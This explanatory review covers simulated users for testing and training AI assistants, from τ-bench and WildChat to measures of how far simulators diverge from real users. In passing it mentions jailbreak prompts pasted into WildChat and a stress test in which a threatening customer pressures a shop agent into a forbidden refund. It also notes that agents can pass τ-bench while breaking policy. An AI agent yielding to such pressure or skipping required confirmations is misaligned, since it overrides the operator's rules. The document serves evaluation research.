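# Wanted and unwanted differences between simulated and real users in tests of AI assistants

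## What simulated users are and how they can differ from real ones

A simulated user, or simulator, is a program that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Companies and researchers use simulated users to test and train assistants. The program is now usually a large language model, the same kind of system as the assistant. Simulated users differ from real people in many ways, some of which make test results wrong and some of which are the reason for running the test.

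The case for simulating users rests on the limits of the alternatives, which *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) reviews. Studies with real participants come closest to real use, but recruiting is expensive and nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, because a person who has done a task once does it differently the next time. Live trials on a running service reach far more people, but they cover only systems that a company is willing to put in front of its customers. Fixed sets of test questions can be repeated exactly, but they leave out the interaction. A simulated user can interact with the system and be run again under the same conditions.

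Balog and Zhai define the simulator as a function that takes the task, the system, the interaction history and the information about the user, and returns the user's next action. In a chat, that action is the next message.

### How a simulated conversation runs

Much of the research on simulated users relies on τ-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) for customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The assistant in these tasks is an agent, meaning that besides talking to the user it can use tools to look up an order, cancel a flight or issue a refund. It has to follow the company's written policy when it uses them.

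Before the conversation starts, the simulator receives an instruction that the agent never sees. In one retail task, the instruction describes a customer named Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief."

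The simulator writes an opening message from this instruction. The agent either answers directly or first consults the database, which the simulator cannot see. The simulator then writes its next message from the hidden instruction and the conversation so far. The two alternate until the simulator produces a stop marker or the agent reaches the limit of 30 actions.

Scoring is automatic and consists of two checks. The first compares the final state of the database with the single correct outcome, which for Mei Davis is a return of the water bottle and nothing else. The second searches the agent's messages for the required information, here the two amounts of money. A conversation scores 1 if the agent passes both checks and 0 otherwise, and the success rate is the share of conversations that score 1.

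This only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguity. If they had not specified a payment method, for instance, the simulated customer might have picked a different one on each run, and the final database would have varied through no fault of the agent. An agent can still score 1 after breaking the policy, for example by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm. Neither check measures whether the simulated customer behaved like a real one.

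*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated user also has tools. These tasks imitate technical support, where the customer has to do part of the fixing.

τ-bench is useful for studying simulators because its simulated customer can be replaced. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced it with 451 people across all 165 tasks and kept the agent and the scoring the same, so any difference in the conversations comes from the customer's side. However, these people were paid participants acting from written instructions, and they did not have the customer's problem themselves.

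### Three ways to make a simulator

Early simulators followed hand-written rules, with a goal and an agenda of actions still to take. Language models have largely replaced them. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the most common method today is to prompt a model that was trained as an assistant.

**Prompting** means telling such a model in plain words to play a user. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) includes the wording used in its study. The prompt describes the model as "a human user" with a given task. It states that people make typos, are lazy about typing and spread information over several messages, and includes an instruction not to overdo any of this. The model must continue the conversation up to the fourth turn, may end it after that, and is cut off after the tenth.

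The weakness of the method is that the model keeps the habits of an assistant. Developers train assistants to be thorough, orderly and agreeable, and users are often none of these. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how well prompted models stay in the user's role. In the test conversations, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A simulator built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then tried to answer its own question about six times in ten. Prompted models were also bad at ending conversations where the real user had, and none scored above 16 on a 100-point measure of this.

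**Personas** add a description of who the user is supposed to be. The description can be a phrase, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes," which Liu and colleagues used for a conversation about managing diabetes. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) proposes a much more detailed persona, with a list of 23 values covering demographics, behavioural traits and an emotional state that shifts with the scenario. Personas are useful because a tester can change one trait and hold the others constant.

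Simulated users may not behave as their descriptions specify. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that models given distinct profiles still behave in a narrow range of ways. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 as a generic human user and 524 with a persona fitted to the scenario, so the added detail moved its word count further from that of real users.

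**Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on messages that real users wrote. Naous and colleagues used recorded chats to train a model to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. Each conversation came with a short summary of what the user wanted, which lets a tester steer the simulator towards a chosen task. The model also learned when users end a conversation, because it had to predict an end-of-conversation marker after the last assistant message. Training used 343,951 conversations and worked better when it started from a base model, one not yet trained as an assistant.

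The resulting simulator, UserLM-8b, scored 64 on the measure of stopping. As the assistant on mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o averaged 74.6 when a prompted GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure the more realistic estimate. They may be right, but they did not have people attempt the same tasks, and a confusing simulator would also have lowered the score.

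Fine-tuning seems to help simulators most when the test resembles their training data, and it has not produced a general-purpose imitation of a person. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues rated simulators on a 100-point index of resemblance to people. The fine-tuned simulator UserLM-8b scored 62.0, against 76.0 for the best prompted model and 92.7 for one group of people compared with another. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Liu and colleagues tested the same simulator on general chatbot conversations and found it closer to real users than the prompted models on most measures, though some of those conversations came from the collection it had been trained on.

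### A record of real conversations

That collection, WildChat, is the other source on which much of this research depends. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let the researchers collect and publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations in 68 languages from roughly 200,000 internet addresses. Only about 41% of the conversations go beyond a single exchange.

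Researchers use WildChat's recorded conversations with real users both to train simulated users, such as UserLM-8b, and as reference data to compare simulated users against. However, WildChat covers a particular group of people. The service was hosted on Hugging Face, a site that software developers frequent, and its users were talking to models that are now old. A later release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge, irregular spikes in the later traffic and uses only conversations from before September 2024.

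Not all of its users were polite, either. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. Hundreds of users pasted in prompts from the internet that were designed to make the chatbot break its rules. Hostile simulated users can therefore be realistic.

### Missed and invented behaviour

Comparing a simulator with a record of real users can reveal two kinds of error. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sorted conversations by the user's behaviour, compared how often each kind occurred, and borrowed the terms "recall" and "precision" for the two errors.

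Missed behaviour is something real users do that the simulator seldom or never does (low recall). A common example is a very short message, such as "return kettle" from a person who wants to return one. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of those from a GPT-4o simulator.

Invented behaviour is what the simulator does but real users seldom or never do (low precision). For example, Mehri and colleagues found that even one of the most lifelike simulators they tested, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that were rare among real users asking for help with code. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also found that simulated shoppers were more polite than human ones.

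Both definitions concern how often something happens. Zhou and colleagues counted polite wording in 15.3% of people's messages and in 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Real customers do say thank you, so no single polite message would look wrong to a reader, and the excess is visible only across many conversations.

### Differences that somebody wants

Two simulated customers contact the same shop about a refund. One thanks the agent in every message, even after the agent refuses the refund. The other falsely insists that a parcel never arrived and threatens to ruin the shop's reputation unless it refunds the money within the hour.

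Real customers seldom behave in either way. Compared with a record of ordinary customer conversations, both count as invented behaviour, and a measure based on frequencies would penalise both. But the grateful customer is unintended, and its politeness most likely comes from the model's training as an assistant. The shop may have included the lying customer on purpose, to find out whether threats can make its agent pay a refund that the policy forbids. This is a stress test, which deliberately over-represents difficult, rare or hostile users in order to find failures. If the shop removed the lying customer to make the simulation more realistic, it would no longer be testing how its agent responds to such threats.

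In an appendix on the limits of their work, Mehri and colleagues note that departing from real users is sometimes desirable, such as when testing assistants against rare or adversarial inputs that real data do not capture well. They write, "We do not distinguish between desirable and undesirable divergence," and leave that to future work. The same tension appears in accounts of what simulators are for. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, require simulated behaviour to match what researchers observe in real users, but they also recommend simulation for stress-testing safety guardrails. Both demands are reasonable, but a simulator tuned to meet one can fail to meet the other.

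Divergence is any difference between how simulated users and real users behave. Desirable divergence serves the stated purpose of the test, while undesirable divergence biases the conclusion the test is meant to support.

Both definitions depend on the test's purpose, so the same difference can be wanted in one test and unwanted in another. The lying customer is useful in a test of whether the agent can resist pressure. But if that customer appears in half the conversations of a test meant to predict next month's success rate, the prediction will be wrong, because far fewer than half of next month's customers will lie. Some differences are neither wanted nor unwanted. If simulated customers never misspell a word, but the agent handles misspelled words just as well as correct ones, the difference doesn't affect the test's results.

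A simulated customer can also differ from real ones in wanted and unwanted ways at once. Suppose the liar makes threats in flawless paragraphs and gives the order number, delivery date and email address in the first message. The shop wanted to test the lie, but the tidy, complete message comes from the writing habits of the AI assistant playing the customer. That message may make the agent's job easier than a real liar would.

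## Deciding what the simulated users are for

A shop about to release a customer service agent could use simulated customers to estimate what share of next month's customers the agent will help, to choose the better of two candidate agents, to find mistakes to fix, or to train the agent on the simulated conversations. The purpose determines which differences from real customers are acceptable.

| Purpose | What the simulated users have to get right | Differences that do little harm | Differences that spoil the result |
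|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the success rate with real users | How often each behaviour that affects success occurs | Habits that the assistant handles equally well either way | Too many or too few users of a kind that the assistant handles badly |
| Ranking assistants | The order in which real users would place the assistants | Habits that raise or lower every assistant's score by a similar amount | Habits that help one assistant more than another |
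| Finding failures | Behaviour that some real user could show | Wrong frequencies, even very wrong ones | Impossible behaviour, and helpful habits that hide a failure |
| Training | A wide range of the situations that the assistant will meet | Rare situations that come up too often, within limits | Narrow, predictable behaviour |

One batch of conversations can serve several purposes. Problems start when a team builds its simulated users for one purpose and quotes the result for another, for instance by presenting the success rate from a stress test as a forecast.

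### Estimating and ranking

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, put the requirement for estimation into a formula:

|M(A, U) − M(A, S)| ≤ ε

Here M(A, U) is assistant A's performance, such as its success rate, with real users, and M(A, S) is its performance with simulated users. The tester chooses ε, the largest acceptable error.

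Ranking assistants requires less accuracy than forecasting their scores. The assistant that does better with real users must also do better with simulated ones, but the scores can be wrong. Bernard and Balog give the example of two assistants that score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator puts them at 0.05 and 0.8, and another puts them at 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators get the order right, but only the second would be useful for a forecast.

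If patient, polite simulated customers add ten points to every agent's success rate, the shop can still pick the better agent, but it can't if their behaviour favours one agent over the other. For example, one agent might ask for a missing order number while the other guesses. Real customers often leave the number out, so the agent that asks does better with them. If simulated customers always give the number in their first message, the test won't show that advantage, and the shop may choose the agent that guesses.

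A simulator that accurately estimates one agent's success rate may still be wrong about another's. Its simulated users might be more patient than real users, which raises the success rate, and write more confusing messages, which lowers it by the same amount. If the next agent copes well with confusing messages but still benefits from the extra patience, its estimate will be too high.

### Testing as users behave, and testing to find faults

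Software engineers faced the choice between forecasting and fault-finding long before language models existed. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) distinguished two functions of testing a finished system. One is to check that the system works well enough to move to the next stage, and the other is to find the inputs on which it fails and correct the underlying faults.

For the first function they relied on the **operational profile**, a list of the inputs that a program will receive in use, with the relative frequency of each. Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* gives an example adapted from a call-forwarding product at AT&T. Of 500 test cases, the testers assigned 85 to processing fax calls, matching that operation's 17% share in the profile. Musa (1993) pointed out in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* that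 if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations have already had the most testing.

When testers draw cases at random from the profile, the failure rate in the test should match the rate in later use. Testers often depart from the profile to save time. Musa and Ackerman describe "testing compression", in which testers limit repetition because repeated cases seldom reveal anything new. In their example the compression factor is two, so they expect half as many failures per hour in use as in the test. They can easily correct for the difference because they know the factor, but a team that has invented hostile customers usually doesn't know how far it has departed from real use.

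Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) named the two approaches in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. **Operational testing** samples inputs as users will supply them and waits for failures to occur. **Debug testing**, which includes stress testing, concentrates on inputs that the tester expects to cause trouble. They asked which approach leaves the program more reliable after developers fix every failure that the tests exposed.

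Take a program with a single fault, which real use triggers with probability q on each input. In operational testing, each test also triggers it with probability q. In debug testing, each test triggers it with some other probability d, which depends on how well the tester has guessed where the fault is. The fault survives T tests only if all of them miss it, so the expected failure probability afterwards is

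- q(1 − q)^T for operational testing
- q(1 − d)^T for debug testing.

Debug testing is better whenever d is greater than q. With several faults, the expected failure probability is the sum of these terms, and the comparison is less clear because a debug tester may be very good at finding faults that hardly matter.

Suppose the shop's agent has two faults. It mishandles partial returns, which come up in one conversation in 50, and it gives in to threats, which come up in one in 5,000. Its failure rate with real customers is 2.02%. If the shop runs 100 conversations with threatening customers, it will find the second fault, fix it and bring the failure rate down to 2.00%. If it runs 100 conversations sampled from ordinary use instead, it has an 87% chance of finding the first fault, and the average failure rate after repairs is about 0.28%. Frankl and colleagues call the first outcome the "debugger's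 nightmare", in which the team keeps finding and fixing failures but the program hardly gets better for its users.

Even a skilled debug tester can be more likely than an operational tester to find a failure, yet less likely to reach a target failure rate. In one worked case, a program has one common fault with a failure rate of 1 in 100 and five rare faults with a rate of 1 in 1,000 each. The debug tester runs six tests, one aimed at each fault, with a 50% chance of hitting each rare fault and a 1% chance of hitting the common one. They find at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six operational tests, and leave a slightly lower average failure rate (1.24% against 1.44%). But getting the failure rate down to 1% requires fixing either the common fault or all five rare ones, and the debug tester has a 4.1% chance of doing that, against 5.8% for operational testing.

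Which kind of testing works better also depends on the number of tests. Frankl and colleagues describe another program in which debug testing readily finds the most frequent fault but almost never finds the 19 rarer ones. Debug testing is ahead after 400 tests, but operational testing catches up at about 1,300, and by 10,000 tests the failure rate is nearly three times as high under debug testing as under operational testing.

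Debug testing is most useful once the common faults are gone. In the shop's case, 100 ordinary conversations have only a 2% chance of including a threat, so the shop would need thousands of them to find that fault with any confidence. A few simulated customers who make threats would expose it in an afternoon. But debug testing can't show how reliable the agent now is. If the threatening customers stop getting refunds, the shop knows that its agent resists those threats but still doesn't know how often it fails with everyone else.

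### How far the software argument carries over

The calculations weigh faults only by their frequency. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest applying their results separately to failures of different severity. Accounting for severity is essential with AI assistants, because one conversation in which an assistant gives dangerous medical advice can do more harm than hundreds of failed returns. Musa's article likewise adjusts how often critical operations appear in a test. A shop can reasonably devote much of its testing to rare customers if the failures they expose are serious enough.

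Two other assumptions are poor ones for assistants. Frankl and colleagues assume that each repair removes a fault and adds none. Developers usually repair an assistant by changing its instructions or training it further, and either can change its replies in conversations unrelated to the fault. Frankl and colleagues also treat each test as a fixed input. A real customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply, so an operational profile for an assistant has to describe how users react as well as what they ask for.

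Researchers have applied the distinction to neural networks, for example in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019). Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) come closest to a compromise in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. They argue that searching for adversarial inputs is likely to waste effort on ones that are unrealistic or very rare in use, and propose looking for those that are relatively likely to occur.

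This advice is sensible for customers who are difficult by accident, such as people who ramble or change their minds. It suits hostile customers less well, because they look for whatever works. If one customer discovers that a threat produces a refund and posts about it, threats may stop being rare, and a shop that chose its tests by last year's frequencies will have ignored them.

### Training: two results that seem to conflict

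Ai, Tetreault and Litman found in *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning* (2007) that the most realistic simulated users are not always the best ones for an assistant to practise on.

Their assistant was a spoken physics tutor. It had to learn when to tell students plainly whether an answer was right and when to give weaker feedback, such as "well", with the aim of making students sound more certain. The researchers had 130 recorded dialogues with 26 students, and built three simulated students that drew their answers from these recordings:

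- The realistic student gave correct or incorrect, certain or uncertain answers about as often as real students did after the same question and feedback.
- The restricted random student also took the question and feedback into account, but chose among those four types of answer with equal probability.
- The totally random student gave any recorded answer to any question.

Each simulator produced 40,000 training dialogues. The researchers then tested each trained tutor in 500 conversations with the realistic student and counted those in which the student's certainty exceeded the original tutor's median. The original tutor would score 250, because the threshold is its own median. The tutor trained on the restricted random student scored 390, compared with 222 for the one trained on the realistic student and 192 for the one trained on the totally random student. Training on the restricted random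 student also gave the highest score in three other configurations of the experiment. On a second measure, the average share of certain answers, it was clearly best in one configuration and roughly tied in the rest.

The tutor trained with the realistic student did worse than the one trained with the restricted random student, even though both were tested with the realistic student, which should have favoured the tutor trained on it. Ai and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. About a quarter of the possible situations in one version of the task never occurred in the recordings, so the realistic student seldom led the tutor into them. Of the situations that were common in the test, 76% had also been common in training with the restricted random student, compared with 70% for the realistic one. The figure was 65% for the totally random student, because it answered 90% of questions wrongly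 and kept the tutor busy with corrections. The explanation is plausible, but the difference of six percentage points in coverage is small compared with the difference in results, so something else may have contributed.

No real students took part in the test, which was normal at the time. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) had noted that researchers rarely tried such strategies on real users. Ai's later thesis, *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development* (2009), again concluded that learning a strategy doesn't always require a realistic simulated user.

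Nearly two decades later, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did test the trained assistants on people. They used reinforcement learning to train several copies of a small language model with three billion parameters. Each copy talked to a simulated user, two other language models scored the conversation, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. The copies differed only in the simulator they trained with. One simulator was a language model prompted to role-play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat.

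The researchers recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better one each time. A win rate of 50% means people had no preference.

| Comparison | Win rate of the assistant named first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the role-playing model, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
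| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator, against trained on the role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People could detect no effect from training the assistant on the role-playing model. Testing it on that same model would have led to the opposite conclusion, because its score there rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator as the test user, it scored only 72.9. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing model. Some of the misleading 20-point gain may come from the scoring, since the same two language models graded the assistants in training and in this test. Either way, a simulator used to train an assistant is a poor choice for ranking that assistant against others.

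Improving the role-playing model helped a little. On WildBench, a benchmark made from real WildChat conversations, the assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Giving the role-player random personas, such as an impatient user, raised this to 61.3%, and training with the fine-tuned simulator instead raised it to 68.4%. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate to 75.0%. WildBench probably overstates the benefit of the fine-tuned simulator, which learned from different conversations in the same collection. This is less of a problem in the experiment with people.

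### Why realism helped in one case and not the other

The two studies agree more than they seem to if what matters is how many of the situations an assistant will later face appear in its training. The realistic simulated student had only 130 dialogues to learn from and stayed close to the situations in them, while the restricted random one covered more. WildChat is thousands of times larger, so a simulator fine-tuned on it can be both realistic and varied. In the 2026 experiment, the narrow simulator was the role-playing model, whose messages were orderly and cooperative. Suh and colleagues give a similar explanation for their result, though they didn't count situations as Ai and colleagues did.

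The type of assistant also matters. The tutor chose between two kinds of feedback and tracked little more than whether the student was right and sounded certain, so four types of answer in equal shares could cover most of what it needed to learn. Nobody can draw up such a list for a writing assistant, and picking recorded messages at random would produce a simulated user something like the totally random student. For an assistant like this, real conversations are the best available source of what users might plausibly say next.

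It is uncertain how far the 2026 result extends. The people in the experiment did only writing tasks, and the assistants were far smaller than current commercial ones. On the benchmark, the choice of simulator made the most difference in creative writing and no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where the answer depends more on the assistant's ability to solve the problem. Suh and colleagues leave agents with tools, such as those in τ-bench, to future work.

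Neither study tried a simulator that writes like real users but presents the rarer kinds of user more often than they occur. The tutor experiment gives some reason to expect that this would help, although total randomness went too far even there. Developers also sometimes train assistants on deliberately uncooperative simulated users. For training, then, wrong frequencies seem tolerable and sometimes useful, provided that the assistant will actually meet the situations simulated.

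### A more lifelike simulator can give a worse estimate

Bernard and Balog tested whether the simulator that is better for training is also better for evaluation. They assumed that training needs a simulator that behaves as much like real users as possible, and that evaluation needs one that predicts the success rate accurately.

They used five collections of recorded conversations, on subjects from bus timetables to online shopping, and reduced every message to one of four actions. The user could make a query or give feedback, and the agent could ask for more information or answer. They built one simulator from each collection and assigned it a level of patience and a positive, critical or neutral attitude. They then treated the users in each collection in turn as the real users and checked how well the simulators built from the other four could stand in for them.

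The similarity and accuracy rankings often disagreed, and the correlation between them was negative in six of the ten comparisons. In one case, an impatient and critical simulator resembled the reference users more closely than an impatient and positive one on both measures of similarity, but its estimate of the success rate was off by 80 percentage points, compared with 20 for the positive one.

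The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers. Most of the recordings had no information on whether the user had succeeded, so Bernard and Balog assigned success with a formula that combined the conversation's length and last actions with the user's assumed patience and attitude. They admit that the formula's weights are somewhat arbitrary. The similarity measures were based only on actions, not patience or attitude, so some disagreement was built in. Bernard and Balog also didn't train any assistants. They counted simulated users as better for training if they were more similar to real users, but the tutor experiment shows that greater similarity doesn't always produce the better assistant.

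Their conclusion is still reasonable, because a similarity measure counts many behaviours and success may depend on only a few of them. One simulated customer might copy the typos, short messages and abrupt greetings of real customers but never give up, however badly the agent performs. Another might write stiff, perfect sentences but abandon the conversation as often as real customers do. The first would look more lifelike in most comparisons, but the second could well give a better estimate of the agent's success rate. A shop that wants this estimate should therefore check its simulator against the success rate of at least one agent with real customers before relying on it to test the next agent.

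## Measuring the difference from real users

A shop that checks a simulator against a known success rate learns whether the simulator's estimate is wrong, but not which behaviour makes it wrong. To find that behaviour, the shop has to compare what simulated and real customers do. Mehri and colleagues have developed a method for doing this across thousands of conversations.

### From conversations to shares

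The researchers took 10,000 English conversations from WildChat. In half of them the user wanted working code, and in the other half a piece of writing. The method then has six steps:

1. A language model summarises what each real user wanted.
2. The simulator receives this goal and holds a new conversation with an assistant, which is always the same model, Qwen3.5-122B.
3. A language model reads each real and simulated conversation and describes how the user behaved.
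4. An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
5. The k-means algorithm sorts the real and simulated descriptions together into 500 groups, or clusters. It places 500 centre points among them, assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
6. For each cluster, the researchers calculate what share of the real users and what share of the simulated users it contains.

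Suppose a real user wants a script that renames photos by date. The user types "rename photos by date python", pastes an error message, writes "still broken" and leaves. A simulator with the same goal might open with a greeting, explain how the folders are organised and thank the assistant for each correction. Both conversations are about the same script, but the descriptions of the two users would probably fall into different clusters.

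Each description covers six facets. Four concern the whole conversation: what the user asks for and how completely, how they react to the assistant's answers, how much background they give and when, and their tone and style. The other two classify each message separately. One uses DAMSL, a scheme for labelling what a message does in the dialogue, such as asking for information or rejecting the previous answer. The other uses twelve labels adapted from the SGD dialogue collection, including "request", "negate" and "thank". The describing model is instructed to leave out task-specific words, such as "Python", so that the clusters reflect behaviour rather than subject matter.

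The last three steps follow *MAUVE* (2021), in which Pillutla and colleagues compared human writing with the output of language models. They embedded the texts themselves rather than descriptions of behaviour, which are new here.

### Three measures of the gap

Let P(c) be the share of real users in cluster c, and Q(c) the share of simulated users. Mehri and colleagues report three measures, each of which adds up a term for every cluster:

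- Forward KL = Σ P(c) × ln[P(c) / Q(c)]
- Backward KL = Σ Q(c) × ln[Q(c) / P(c)]
- Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ Σ P(c) × ln[P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) × ln[Q(c) / M(c)], where M(c) is the average of P(c) and Q(c)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, and ln is the natural logarithm. All three measures are zero when the shares match in every cluster.

Forward KL weights each cluster by its share of real users. It rises most when the simulator seldom does something that real users often do, so it detects missed behaviour. Backward KL weights each cluster by its share of simulated users, so it detects invented behaviour. Jensen–Shannon divergence detects both. Its maximum is ln 2 (about 0.69), which it reaches when no cluster contains both real and simulated users.

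Here is an example with only three clusters:

| Behaviour | Real share P | Simulated share Q | Term in forward KL | Term in backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse commands | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.17 |
| Full, polite requests | 0.40 | 0.74 | −0.25 | 0.46 |
| Error messages without a question | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Only a tenth of real users paste an error message without a question, but the simulator almost never does, so this cluster adds 0.23 to the forward KL. The cluster hardly affects the backward KL, which is high because the simulator makes so many full, polite requests. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.07.

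If the simulator never pasted a bare error message, Q would be zero in that cluster and the forward KL would be infinite. Researchers avoid this by smoothing the shares. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) describes one method, which adds 1/k to each share, where k is the number of clusters, and rescales the results to sum to one. This makes the shares within each set more equal. In the example, it would cut both the forward and the backward KL to about 0.06, so they would no longer distinguish missed behaviour from invented behaviour.

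Mehri and colleagues also smooth with 1/k, and judging by their results, they seem to do it in this way. Without such heavy smoothing, chance alone would put two samples of real users about 0.1 apart on either KL measure, but they report 0.025. The smoothing may also be why the forward and backward KL are so close for most of their simulators (0.261 and 0.265 for GPT-5.4 on coding, for instance). Jensen–Shannon divergence needs no smoothing, so it is safer to compare.

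### How far apart real users are

A score of zero is unattainable because even two groups of real users never match exactly. To find the lowest realistic score, the researchers matched each conversation with one in which a different user had a similar goal, then compared the two sets. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them was .028 for coding and .020 for writing.

Nearly all of that divergence is due to chance. If two samples of n conversations each come from the same population and k-means sorts them into k clusters, their Jensen–Shannon divergence will average roughly (k − 1)/(4n). For 5,000 conversations per sample and 500 clusters, this is .025. The method therefore measured practically no difference between one set of WildChat users and another.

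The formula matters to anyone with less data. A shop with 500 recorded conversations that kept the 500 clusters would get a divergence of about .25 from chance alone, and might blame its simulator. With 50 clusters, the divergence from chance would fall back to about .025. In either case, the shop should split its real conversations in two, measure the divergence between the halves, and use samples of the same size when comparing real conversations with simulated ones.

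### Why raw text gives small gaps

The description step is expensive because a large model has to read every conversation, so Mehri and colleagues tested whether they could skip it by embedding the conversations directly. On coding, the measured gaps almost vanished. The divergence between real users and Qwen3.5-122B playing the user fell from .387 with behaviour descriptions to .039 with raw conversations. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, it fell from .427 to .042. Embedding only the user's messages gave similarly low results. On writing, the raw text showed larger gaps, from .278 to .429, but these were still smaller than the gaps between descriptions for nearly every simulator.

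The likely reason is that an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. Each simulated user has the goal of a real one, so both sets of conversations are about the same scripts and essays. For example, a terse user and an effusive user who both want to rename their photos end up in the same cluster.

Using raw text instead of descriptions also changes how the simulators rank. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on WildChat, ranks last of 24 on raw coding conversations but seventh on the descriptions. A team that skipped the description step could therefore choose the wrong simulator as well as underestimate the gap.

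### Whether the clusters mean anything

A larger measured gap may not be more accurate, so the researchers tested whether people's judgments of similarity match the algorithm's clusters. They showed 15 volunteers, all graduate students in computer science, sets of three behaviour descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and asked which was the odd one out. The volunteers picked the description from the other cluster 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They also mostly agreed with one another.

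This is good evidence that descriptions in the same cluster resemble each other, although it covers only 25 sets. It doesn't test whether the descriptions are accurate, because the volunteers never saw the conversations behind them. If the model wrongly described a user as impatient, that description would still fit into a cluster of impatient users.

The researchers also changed parts of the method and checked whether the simulators stayed in the same order. They report rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order:

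| Change | Rank correlation across the three measures |
|---|---|
| Different embedding model | .80 to .97 |
| Different clustering algorithm | .95 to .98 |
| 50, 100, 250, 1,000 or 2,000 clusters instead of 500 | .94 to 1.00 |

The ranking of the simulators is therefore fairly reliable. These comparisons provide less evidence about the size of the gap, and none of them changed the model that describes the conversations. That model was Qwen3.5-122B, which was also the assistant in every simulated conversation and one of the 24 simulators. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a capable model to write the descriptions. A team that adopts the method could have people read a sample of conversations and correct the descriptions.

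### Results for 24 simulators

The researchers tested 22 general-purpose models, all with the same prompt, and two models that other groups had trained as simulators, UserLM-8b and humanlm-opinion. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users for some of them.

| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | .028 | .020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .246 | .466 |
| humanlm-opinion | .247 | .531 |
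| GPT-5.4 | .248 | .479 |
| gemma-4-31B | .297 | .545 |
| UserLM-8b | .349 | .411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .427 | .613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | .608 | .660 |

On coding, the best simulators are about nine times as far from real users as real users are from one another, and on writing they are about 20 times as far. UserLM-8b has the best score on writing, but its training data overlap with the conversations in the test. The best score among the other simulators is .466.

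Even the best figures understate the difference, because two users can behave differently and still share a cluster. A simple classifier trained to tell the embedded descriptions of real users from those of simulated ones was right 94.7% of the time for GPT-5.4 on coding, and between 90.9% and 99.6% of the time across all simulators and both tasks. An accuracy of 94.7% requires a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at least .48 between the unclustered descriptions, about twice the .248 measured from the clusters. However, one reliable difference is enough for a classifier to be this accurate, so the result doesn't mean that simulated users differ from real ones in most respects.

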